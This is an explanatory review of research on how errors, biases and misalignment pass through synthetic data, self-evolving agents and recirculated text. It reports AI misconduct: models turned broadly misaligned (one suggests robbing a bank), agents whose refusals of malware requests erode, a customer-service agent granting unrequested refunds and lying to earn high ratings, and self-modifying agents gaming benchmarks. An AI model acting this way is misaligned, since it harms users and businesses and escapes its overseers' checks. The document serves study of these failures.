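Developers often filter generated data before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a verifier, either a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each generated example.

Suppose the verifier in the height example rejects heights too far from 172 cm, its estimate of the town's average. If the first fit was 166 cm, filtering first moves the fitted average closer to the true 170 cm, but later rounds move it past that to 172 cm. Yi and colleagues proved that in linear regression, the model likewise converges to the verifier's estimate if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, and a stricter verifier only makes this happen sooner. A biased verifier can therefore produce early gains that later shrink or reverse.

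Their experiments show how large the early gains can be. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and had a separate model score its output for realism. They then retrained the generator on the best 10% of images for each digit, and repeated this for 40 rounds. Its best score for distance from real images, where lower is better, was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a filter the images degraded badly, and with weak verifiers they stopped improving early or got worse.

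Much of the improvement came indirectly from real data, because the strongest verifier had been trained on 60,000 real images. In a second test, the researchers retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, keeping those that overlapped most with the dataset's reference summaries. The model improved before levelling off. Both tests relied on information from outside the loop. A verifier that made the same mistakes as the generator could not supply the information needed to correct them, and the theorem suggests that the model would end up with the verifier's errors.

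### Drift and selection in public text

Filtering also happens outside the laboratory, through what people choose to publish and what search engines show. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) models this process with n-gram models, which predict the next word from the few words before it. In each round, the models learn from a shared body of text and generate new documents, which replace some of the old ones.

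Without a filter, the text changes only through random drift. A rare word's expected share stays the same from one round to the next, but the word can still disappear by chance, much as a rare gene can die out in a small population. Long, distinctive phrases are especially likely to be lost. Once they are gone, the model predicts from shorter contexts, and its prose becomes more generic.

Unlike drift, selection has a direction, which depends on what people or algorithms reward. If they publish whatever the models typically produce, the text loses every pattern too long for the models' context. If they reward correctness, quality or novelty, some longer patterns can survive indefinitely. Riis proves this for rules that prefer better text by degrees, but does not claim it for every strict pass-or-fail test.

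Riis used stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to illustrate a drawback of selection. A filter that favoured text the model could continue without losing its full context kept longer contexts in use but made the writing more repetitive. Selection can also remove failed attempts from the record, which helps a later model meant only to imitate finished proofs but harms one meant to learn how people search for them. Riis argues that any model trained to predict public text will inherit the effects of drift and selection on that text, but does not claim that modern language models follow the mathematics of n-grams exactly.

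### Biases that grow

Drift alone does not favour the majority, although it can eliminate a small minority by chance. A bias grows steadily when something in the loop makes common answers more common. Temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, is one candidate. If 70% of the articles on some topic lean one way and the lean depends on a single word choice, a temperature of 0.8 raises the odds to the power 1.25 in every round. The 70% becomes 74% after one round and 93% after five.

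Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied chains of models trained on their predecessors' output. Accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups could all decline over the generations, even when the first dataset was unbiased. Choosing training batches that were more representative of the groups reduced the harm.

*Bias Amplification: Large Language Models as Increasingly Biased Media* (2024) reports a similar result for politics. Researchers repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own continuations of US political news, and its output leaned further and further to the right. The slant kept growing even when they controlled model collapse, for example by accumulating data. GPT-2 is too old and small to predict what a current model would do, and another dataset might shift the output to the left instead. Still, the result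 is a reason not to treat stable accuracy as evidence that bias is stable too.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of these flaws are visible in the training data, at least in principle, but in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found some that are not. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and fine-tuned a student, a second copy of the original model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

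They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, the student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions. Students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose both start from the same parameters, and the teacher's training changes them by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some input change when its parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. To see whether this points the same way as the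 teacher's change, multiply the two:

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square is never negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the student started from different parameters, J would be different for the two models and the argument would fail. In the experiments, traits mostly did not pass between models built on different base models.

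This is a problem for developers because they often build new versions of a model from the same base. A reviewer could read every number in the training set and find nothing wrong. Using a student with a different base would give some protection, but that student could still learn any flaw visible in the data.

### From wrong advice to wider misalignment

Training on false statements can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues had shown this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, by training GPT-4o on insecure code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary wrong advice has the same effect.

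The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked the copies 44 questions designed to reveal misalignment. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

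Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, to a similar degree in every field, while the correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain some of this difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the graders counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

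Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model and found a pattern of activity that also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the damaged copies behave better. They suggest that the model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on wrong advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

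Models trained on health advice showed misalignment once 25% of the training set was subtly wrong, and models trained on code did once 75% was insecure. Activity in the suspicious pattern had already risen when 5% was wrong, before the behavioural test found any misalignment. In the previous section's simple model of inherited flaws, with three sources per artifact and a 50% catch rate, 39% of artifacts were flawed. That is above the threshold for health advice, but the comparison holds only if the flaws are of the same kind.

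They may not be. GPT-4o had been told to make these answers wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained models on real human mistakes, including bad mathematics solutions and vulnerable code from public projects, less than 1% of the answers from models that remained coherent were misaligned. An AI scientist system's honest mistakes would fall between the two cases, because a machine would write them but nobody would ask it to be wrong. Neither experiment tested such mistakes.

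The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Retraining the insecure-code model on only 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Retraining it on 120 correct health answers instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, but left it more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. Continued training on plenty of correct data might therefore undo this kind of misalignment without anyone noticing it had occurred.

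Together with subliminal learning, these results suggest a way for a factual error to become an unwanted goal and then spread through data that contains no errors. Cloud and colleagues showed the second step when they passed misalignment from a teacher to a student through numbers. But both studies started from deliberately bad training data, and Cloud and colleagues tested the transfer over only one generation, so their result does not show whether the trait would get stronger or weaker if the student became the next teacher.

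## What happens when agents rewrite their own memory, tools and code?

In the training experiments above, people decided what each new model would learn from and when to train it. A self-evolving agent makes some of these choices itself. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, and a self-evolving one also changes its own model, memory, tools or working procedure as it runs. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) requires, among other things, that the changes come from the agent's own experience and last beyond the current task. A chatbot that follows an instruction for one conversation doesn't qualify, but one that saves a lesson from the conversation and uses it the next week might.

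### The loop

The agent attempts a task, receives feedback, updates itself and starts the next task. Let θ stand for the agent's current model, memory, tools and workflow, which is the order in which it calls models and tools. Let τ be the record of what it did and r the feedback, such as a test result or a customer's rating. The next version of the agent is

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

Designers choose the update rule f to maximize performance across many tasks. Performance usually means task success, so an update that raises the success rate counts as an improvement even if it also makes the agent more likely to help with a crime. The new θ′ then shapes the next τ, so a bad update can influence the experience the agent learns from next.

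*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, September 2025, since revised) tested each of the four parts in turn. The paper uses *misevolution* to mean harmful, unintended change in such an agent. Most of the tests involved no attacker.

### Training on self-made tasks

Absolute Zero is a training method in which one model alternates between setting itself coding problems and solving them, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. Shao and colleagues tested models with 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after this training. Every model gave a smaller share of safe answers afterwards, both on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and on other safety tests.

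The interpreter is an external check, independent of the model's judgement, but it checks only whether the code gives the right result. The model's safety declined even though the problems it made for itself contained nothing openly harmful. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is shallow, because developers add it late and further training easily erodes it. If so, the decline is more like forgetting than inheriting an error.

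SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and trains on increasingly difficult tasks that a second model sets for it, showed a similar loss. After this training, it followed some harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

### Learning from past successes

An agent can also change without any training, by saving notes and reading them later. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B practice on 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and save notes on the strategies it learned. They then asked it for 160 pieces of malicious software. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, while successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the notes, the agent neither refused nor wrote code that counted as a successful attack, so the fall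 in refusals overstates the rise in usable malware.

The two measurements also used different prompts. The first prompt said only that the model was a helpful coding assistant, while the second included the notes and encouraged the model to use them to complete the task. The length of the prompt or the encouragement could have caused some of the change.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up memories from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. On 100 harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's unsafe rate rose from 37% to 51% with the memories, but was 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced them. The other four models in this comparison showed the same pattern, so the content of the memories matters, not just their length.

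The memories look harmless. For example, one advises the agent to find a desk lamp before trying to switch it on. They describe how to get things done, but none describes when to stop. Zhao and colleagues had annotators examine cases in which a memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and the annotators attributed most of them to this bias towards action. In other cases, the memory had only fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task it had previously failed. These cases, which reflect greater competence rather than less caution, accounted for 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe on household tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

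### When good ratings reward the wrong thing

Memories can do more damage when they record which actions earned praise. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent three past successes and three past failures, then a new request. In one example, past refunds had received good ratings, and the agent offered a refund to a customer who hadn't asked for one. In another, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured them and advised them to breathe deeply.

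With the memories, the seven models put past success ahead of the interests of the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases, compared with none without them. A refund can be a bad decision and still earn a high rating, and the rating makes the agent more likely to repeat it. The same kind of selection favoured the protein panel in the earlier example.

The researchers built this conflict into the test by writing the memories by hand and defining success in the customer-service prompt as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The experiment is good evidence that models will follow a biased record against the user's interest, but it can't show how often ordinary work would produce such a record.

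Memory can also carry an unwanted goal. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave agents an explicit unwanted goal. The goal passed through memory into a later session and led an otherwise ordinary agent to act on it in 58% of runs.

### Reused tools

Agents often write small programs for one task and keep them for the next. Shao and colleagues tested whether this habit spreads security flaws by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file, and could lead the agent to write a tool. The second was similar but could involve a malicious file.

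On average, the agents behaved unsafely on the second task in 65.5% of cases. The study's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, but in the detailed results only GPT-4o, the worst of the eight, reached 76%. The tool was vulnerable in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, so only about half of the failures involved an inherited flaw. The results also don't include a comparison with agents that did the second task from scratch, which might have written equally vulnerable code. In that case, reuse would have preserved the problem without making it worse.

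One of the hand-made examples shows how a tool can become flawed when it is used in a new setting. An agent wrote a program to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. It later used the program on medical records, but the program left in age and postcode, which can also identify a patient. Testing the program on customer records would not have revealed the problem.

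Agents can also take in flaws from outside. Shao and colleagues added malicious code to popular software projects and gave them to six models to turn into tools. The model that refused most often did so only 7.3% of the time.

### A workflow that picks the fullest answer

For the fourth route, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise calls to a language model. It started from a workflow in which Qwen2.5-72B answered each coding question once. After 20 rounds, the best workflow had the model write three answers and choose among them. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

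Nothing in the new workflow mentions safety. The choosing step preferred detailed answers, and in one case it passed over a harmless simulation in favour of code that really contacted an attacker's server. A rough calculation suggests how much this preference could do. If each of three attempts refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the chooser takes any code over a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do. That happens in

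0.363³ = 4.8%

of cases, which is close to the measured 5.6%. The attempts answered the same request, so they were probably not independent, and the close match may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows that a single change to the workflow could account for nearly all of the lost refusals, without 20 rounds of gradual decay.

### Does the damage compound?

An experiment on compounding has to measure a flaw repeatedly and show that earlier damage leads to later damage. Many of the tests above can't do either. Shao and colleagues measured the coding agent's refusals only twice, without any notes and after the third round, so the loss may have come gradually or all at once. The same is true of the workflow. The tests with hand-written memories had no rounds, so nothing could build up.

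Two of their experiments did follow an agent over time. In the first, they ran Absolute Zero for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models and measured safety every 10 steps. Safety clearly trended downward, and they describe the loss as cumulative. This is good evidence that the loss grew during training, which a before-and-after test couldn't provide. But the same curve would appear if each step reduced safety a little, regardless of earlier steps. One test would be to repair the model's safety at step 100 and continue training. If earlier damage speeds up later damage, safety should then decline more slowly than in an unrepaired model.

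Longer training doesn't necessarily reduce safety much further. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), three instruction-tuned models went through 500 steps of self-training with either of two methods, including Absolute Zero. Their refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points, then levelled off around 70–75%. The study predicts that further training would probably lower them again, but the plateau is weak evidence for that.

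In the second series from Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with a simulated customer for 100 rounds, starting with an empty memory. Every 10 rounds, the researchers gave it 10 test questions. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 but much worse at round 60. Between those two tests, according to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it came to associate refunds with good ratings.

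One event could do this. Suppose the agent has explained the shop's policy 20 times and received a high rating for 14 of them, a success rate of 70%. It then gives one refund and receives a high rating, so refunds have a success rate of 100%. If the agent chooses by success rate, it will now prefer refunds. Customers like refunds, so the next ratings will also be high, and the record will seem to confirm the choice. The loss appears only in the shop's accounts, which the agent never sees.

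This is the study's clearest example of a flaw that reinforces itself, and it began with the agent's own action rather than a hand-written memory. The evidence is limited, because the test had only 10 questions, so each answer moves the score by 10 points, and the customer was another language model. Under the evaluator's instructions printed with the experiment, which concern a sales conversation, the agent gets a high score only if it lies about the product. An agent scored this way would learn bad habits even if its memory worked perfectly. A business would be unlikely to deliberately reward lying, but it might well reward customer satisfaction and get some of the same behaviour.

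Zhao and colleagues tracked safety over time in seven models and found that unsafe behaviour rose sharply in the first rounds and then stayed high. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, the unsafe rate of a Qwen3-32B agent rose from about 52% to just over 55%. This is only about 20 more failures on a test of 657 cases, though the researchers call the rise gradual and compounding. The plateau may have occurred because the agent read only three memories at each step, however many it had stored. When the researchers had it read more memories per step, unsafe behaviour increased.

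The unsafe rate did keep rising when the researchers mixed in memories of harmful tasks that an agent had carried out. However, they supplied the harmful examples themselves and made sure that the agent stored them as successes. The experiment shows that the damage grows as bad precedents accumulate, but not whether an agent would accumulate them on its own.

### Skills that pass on their mistakes

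*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of inheritance. In the study, an agent solved tasks in a computer terminal and, after each round, wrote short pieces of advice called skills. Every skill went into a shared pool, and the agent saw the whole pool when it wrote the next ones. Performance rose until the third of five rounds and then fell, ending only 2 percentage points above the first round.

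The researchers traced the decline partly to bad skills that influenced later ones. When they deleted the skills they identified as the source, the agent regained only 17% of what it had lost. They argue that the mistaken reasoning survived in skills the agent wrote while it could see the bad ones. In the simple model of inherited flaws, this means k, the number of sources per artifact, grows with the pool of skills, so the catch rate needed to stop flaws from spreading also rises every round. The real effect is probably weaker, because a new skill may ignore most of the pool.

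The low recovery has other possible explanations. The researchers may have missed some of the harmful skills. They also describe skills that are harmless alone but conflict when the agent uses them together, and deleting a few skills wouldn't remove all such conflicts. Separating these causes would require deleting a bad skill along with everything written under its influence, which in turn requires a record of what the agent had in view each time it wrote something. The experiment was also small, with 50 tasks for learning and 25 for the final test, so a difference of a few points may reflect only one or two tasks.

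Flaws can fade when new versions replace old ones. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) followed 464 small programs that steer an agent through simple grid worlds. Over ten generations, each accepted update replaced the previous program. With only the system's original check in place, 30.4% of the programs became less safe at some point, but only 7.8% were less safe at the end. The researchers had switched off monitoring and rollback, so the recovery in about three-quarters of the damaged runs came from later updates that happened to remove the harm. In the skill pool, by contrast, the old advice remained alongside the new.

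These averages can hide a few very bad outcomes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that severe losses tend to occur in a small number of runs, even while average performance improves. Finding no harm in one self-evolving agent is therefore weak evidence that the next copy will be safe. The simple remedies that Shao and colleagues tried restored only part of the lost safety.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

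Some agents edit the program that runs them, including the parts they use for editing. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

Their system starts with an archive containing a single coding agent. In each iteration, it picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents that have high scores on a coding benchmark and few offspring, though any agent can be picked. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent joins the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit code.

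After 80 iterations, the system's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The underlying language models stayed the same, and the gains came from changes to the code around them, such as better editing tools and a step in which agents review proposed solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of their system. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so later agents couldn't use their improvements to make further ones. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest agent. Both did worse than the full system. This is fairly direct evidence that useful changes build on one another across generations. Agents could pass on flaws in the same way.

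An archive lets the search go back to an ancestor from before a flaw appeared, but it also keeps flawed agents available as parents. Selection by benchmark score favours any flaw that raises the score, and the developers have reported cases of gaming the measure. A flaw that doesn't affect the score can also spread if it arises in an agent with a useful feature. For example, a single change might give an agent a faster editing tool and remove a warning about deleting files. The agent's descendants would inherit both effects, and the tool would raise their benchmark scores.

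In this system, agents could rewrite their own code but not the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes two newer systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the value of an agent's whole branch of descendants, which could expose a flaw that harms only later generations, if the flaw lowers their scores. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while it is still working on a problem, which leaves less time to examine a change before the agent relies on it.

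According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A mistake in that procedure could make every later change more likely to go wrong, whereas a mistake in an ordinary tool affects the tasks that use it. In the simple model, this would raise m, the rate of new flaws, in each later generation.

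## Do errors survive when models keep rewriting each other's text?

An error can also pass from one generation to the next when no model, memory or code changes. For example, a language model writes an article, somebody publishes it, and another model uses it as source material for a new article. This is *recirculation*, the return of generated text as input to models whose weights stay fixed. Unlike in model collapse, no model learns anything, so an error can last only if models keep repeating it or keep receiving it from outside sources.

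### The recirculation experiment

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, tested what recirculation adds to a steady supply of true and false reports. Liu took twelve facts and changed one detail in each to make a false version. For example, Liu changed the musician Carlos Santana's birth year from 1947 to 1948 and moved a September 2015 NASA briefing about Mars from Washington, DC, to Houston.

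In each of the experiment's five rounds, two writers running the same language model turned twelve short texts about the topic into articles of about 200 words for a general audience. Six of the texts gave the false version, two gave the true one and two supplied context. Liu varied only the remaining two. From the third round on, one group of writers received its own two articles from the previous round, while a comparison group received outside texts of matched length, three-quarters of which gave the false version. Nobody told the writers which version was true or asked them to check.

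Liu repeated the process with four models, Kimi-K2.6 and the Flash versions of Qwen3.8, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1, which produced 768 articles in total. GLM then classified each article's treatment of the false claim. The table shows the results for the last round, which had 96 articles per group.

| What the article does | With outside texts | With returned articles | Difference in points | 95% interval |
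|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 | 2.08 to 13.54 |
| Contains it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.17 | −4.17 to 11.46 |
| Endorses it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 | −22.92 to 6.25 |
| Explicitly rejects it | 15 | 18 | +3.12 | −3.12 to 10.42 |
| Adopts the true version | 25 | 22 | −3.12 | −9.38 to 3.12 |

So when generated articles came back as input, more of the new articles contained the error and fewer endorsed it.

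### How a cautious article passes on an error

One of the generated articles about the Mars briefing shows how this can happen. The writer reports that "Most community posts place the event in Houston" and that others place it in Washington, without resolving the disagreement. The writer doesn't claim that the briefing took place in Houston, and the quoted sentence is a fair description of the texts the writer received, most of which did place it there.

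But the next writer has a source that names the event and the wrong city, Houston, and can repeat the whole claim from this article alone, although its writer never endorsed it. A fact-checker who looked only for false assertions would pass the article. If this article's writer had left Houston out or said the Houston reports were wrong, the next writer would have had much less reason to present the location as an open question.

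In the last round, all eight briefing articles that drew on returned articles mentioned Houston without rejecting or endorsing it. In the comparison group, six of the eight did the same and two endorsed it. Liu suggests that repeated writing turns a direct claim into a report of what other people say, which later writers then repeat.

The word "most" is also misleading. The six false texts in each packet were copies of a single excerpt, so the majority for Houston amounted to one source, but the writer reported that majority as if it were evidence. The screening advice in the protein example has the same flaw.

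### How strong is the result?

Only the first difference in the table, the 7.29-point rise, has a confidence interval that excludes zero. The fall in endorsement is larger, but it varied so much between facts that the true effect could be a small rise. Liu had chosen a different main measure, the share of articles that contain the false claim without rejecting it. That share rose by 4.17 points, and its interval includes zero. The 7.29-point rise is therefore suggestive evidence from a secondary measure.

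Most of the rise came from Kimi, where the number of articles containing the complete false claim went from 17 to 23 out of 24, while the total for the other three models went from 68 to 69 out of 72. When Qwen also graded the last round as a check, the overall rise was smaller, at five articles, with Kimi's total up by seven and the total for the other three down by two.

The heavy supply of false material also makes the experiment hard to interpret. Even in the comparison group, 85 of 96 articles contained the false claim, so recirculation could add at most 11 more. And because six false texts arrived in every round, the experiment didn't test whether the error could survive by recirculation alone. A more revealing test would stop the outside supply of false texts after the second round and measure how long the Houston claim persisted.

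The effect also showed no sign of growing. Over rounds three to five, 222 of 288 articles in the recirculation group contained the false claim without rejecting it, compared with 209 in the comparison group. The gap averaged 4.5 articles per round in rounds three and four and was four in round five. The gap in endorsement was just as steady, averaging 8.5 articles per round and then eight. Three rounds is a short time, but the figures suggest a single shift soon after the articles began to return rather than an error that worsens with each generation.

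### Taking the false detail out

In a second experiment, Liu tested whether editing the returned articles would stop the false detail from carrying over into new ones. The edits replaced the false detail with something vague and left the rest unchanged. For example, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location", which has the same number of words. GLM and DeepSeek then wrote new articles, once from the original versions and once from the edited ones.

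The edits made almost no difference. Across the twelve facts, 35 of 48 articles written from the originals contained the false claim without rejecting it, compared with 36 of 48 written from the edited versions. When Liu repeated the test, the count was 36 in both conditions. In one case, GLM read an edited article that no longer mentioned Houston and again wrote the sentence about most community posts and Houston.

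The edit removed one route by which the error reached the writer, but the main one stayed open because the outside texts still named the city. The test was also weaker than it looks, because in 13 of the 30 combinations of fact and model, no article qualified for editing, so the writers received identical material both times. Liu edited an article only if it reported the false claim without endorsing or rejecting it and two models agreed that the edit preserved everything else. The 30 combinations include three extra facts that Liu had used for development.

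One of the extra facts, a quotation, gave a different result. GLM repeated the false quotation in both of its articles when it read the originals and in neither when it read the edited versions, and a repeat of the test gave the same result. With DeepSeek, the edit worked the first time but not the second. These are only a few articles, but they show that a detail in a returned article can sometimes determine what the next writer says.

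Shang and colleagues had a similar problem when they deleted bad skills from an agent's pool. They suspected that later skills already contained the same mistakes. In Liu's experiment, the original source was still there. In both cases, someone who corrects a single document has to know where else the error is stored.

### What repeated rewriting leaves out

Rewriting can also damage a text that starts out true. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small open models rephrase real hospital notes. They then used a larger model to help break 25 of the notes into single facts, and compared the versions from two of the small models with the originals.

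After one rewrite, the original notes supported 90% of the claims in Llama's versions and 97% of those in Mistral's. But Llama's versions preserved only 59% of the original facts, and Mistral's 81%. On five long notes, Llama preserved 31%. When it received those notes in pieces of about 150 words, it preserved 79%, but the share of supported claims fell from 90% to 87%, partly because the model guessed at context missing from each piece.

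Some of the mistakes would matter if another system built on them. A patient's 4 to 20 drinks a day became 1 or 2. One model wrote that an MRI had "confirmed" a stroke that the original note described only as likely. Rewriting made the Houston articles more cautious by turning assertions into reports of a dispute, but here it made a diagnosis more certain.

The researchers also had models rephrase their own output five times in a row. After each round, they trained a separate program to predict from the rewritten notes which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and its performance stayed stable. A second program, which assigned diagnosis codes from a list of nearly 8,000, performed worse over the rounds, sometimes by a large margin, but its performance never collapsed suddenly.

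The difference probably comes from how often a note repeats the relevant information. Many sentences in a note indicate how ill the patient is, so a prediction can stay accurate even if several are lost, but a rare diagnosis code may depend on a single phrase. If each rewrite kept a random 81% of the remaining facts, only about 35% would be left after five rounds. The real loss may be smaller, because facts kept in one rewrite are probably more likely to be kept in the next. Still, scores on a test of overall usefulness could stay level while the text lost most of its details.

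### Agents that correct each other

In the experiments so far, little prompted the models to check the text they were given. Agents that review each other's drafts might pass on fewer errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and any earlier answers, then wrote a new answer.

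The researchers gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better, based on how well its claims matched a set of reference facts and on a judge model's rating. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, so hallucination decreased along the chain instead of cascading. But factual accuracy, which they scored separately, got worse, dropping from 0.789 to 0.769.

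The improvement may come as much from the choice of models as from the review. The averages for each model exactly match the averages for each position, so GPT-5.3 seems to have always written the first answer and LLaMA-3-70B the third. If LLaMA gets lower hallucination scores than GPT-5.3, the score would fall along the chain even if no agent corrected another.

Jamshidi and colleagues also changed the order of the models, which helps to separate the two explanations. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.26 to 0.27, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 to 0.34. The last model therefore matters a good deal. But GPT-5.3 had scored about 0.42 when it wrote first, so reading the earlier answers seems to have helped it. Without LLaMA's score as the first writer, one can't tell whether the chains that began with LLaMA got better or worse.

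Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from each agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It remained as a hallucination | 21.3% |
| The next agent made it less wrong | 19.4% |
| It disappeared | 11.4% |
| The next agent made it worse | 7.3% |
| It was true, and the next agent spoiled or removed it | 3.8% |
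| It changed in some other way | 1.6% |

On these figures, about half of the false claims survive each handover in some form, and about a quarter survive two. In the simple model of inherited flaws, a flaw that produces only half a copy of itself on average dies out. But if the agents corrected an average of about 35% of the claims per handover and spoiled only about 4%, factual accuracy should have risen sharply, but it fell. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute the fall to true details that agents dropped or spoiled, which can explain only part of the mismatch. The safest reading is that the later answers contained both fewer doubtful claims and less correct information.

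The topics probably made correction easier too. A model that reads a wrong statement about photosynthesis can check it against what it learned in training. The average hallucination score was 0.27 for photosynthesis and 0.49 for black holes. An agent reviewing a new research finding can't check it this way, because the right answer hasn't been published yet. A single model that could look up documents was also more accurate than the three-agent chain, at about 0.8 against 0.77, which suggests that new information helped more than additional agents.

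### When the text settles down

If each rewrite adds a small change, a long chain might be expected to wander further and further from its starting point. Many chains instead settle into a narrow range. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, asked models to rephrase a single sentence 50 times, each time showing them only the latest version. They write the process as

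s(t+1) ~ T(· | s(t)),

where s(t) is the sentence after t rewrites and T gives the probability of each possible next sentence. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, a given sentence always leads to the same successor. Once any sentence comes up a second time, the chain must repeat the same loop forever.

The models usually began alternating between two wordings within a few steps. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", a Qwen model replaced "begin" with "start", then changed it back, and kept alternating. A Llama model switched between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue".

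Exact repetition is common with greedy decoding, but many chains keep producing new sentences when the model picks words with some randomness, as most chatbots do. Geng and colleagues ran 450 such chains for 500 steps with GPT-4o-mini. Between steps 451 and 500, 66% to 76% of the chains, depending on the source of the sentences, still produced at least one sentence that had not appeared before. Only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer.

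New wording doesn't always mean new content, though. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) repeatedly asked a model to mutate a small program that steers an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid result for 300 steps, without rewarding any program over another. They recorded each program's skeleton, which keeps the loops and conditions but ignores details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

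In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a skeleton that had already appeared. Although the model's task was to produce variants, it mostly swapped details within the same few templates. A conventional method that replaces random parts of a program did not converge similarly. Since the chains involved no selection, this suggests that the convergence came from the language model's biases.

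### Why a stable text can still be wrong

None of these chains settled because its output was correct. The Llama model's two sentences are stable, but they mention a story that the original sentence did not, and no later rewrite removed it. The programs in the grid experiment had no task, so they couldn't have converged on a good solution.

A standard result that Geng and colleagues use makes the point more general. Let X be the probabilities of the possible texts when a chain starts from a true report, and Y the same when it starts from a false one. Let P be the effect of one rewrite. If D measures how different two sets of probabilities are, then

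D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y).

Rewriting can never make the two cases easier to tell apart. Both chains may end up with the true version if the model tends to produce the right answer, or with the false version if it tends to produce that instead. The formula is the same either way, so the fact that a chain has settled doesn't show whether it settled on the true version or the false one.

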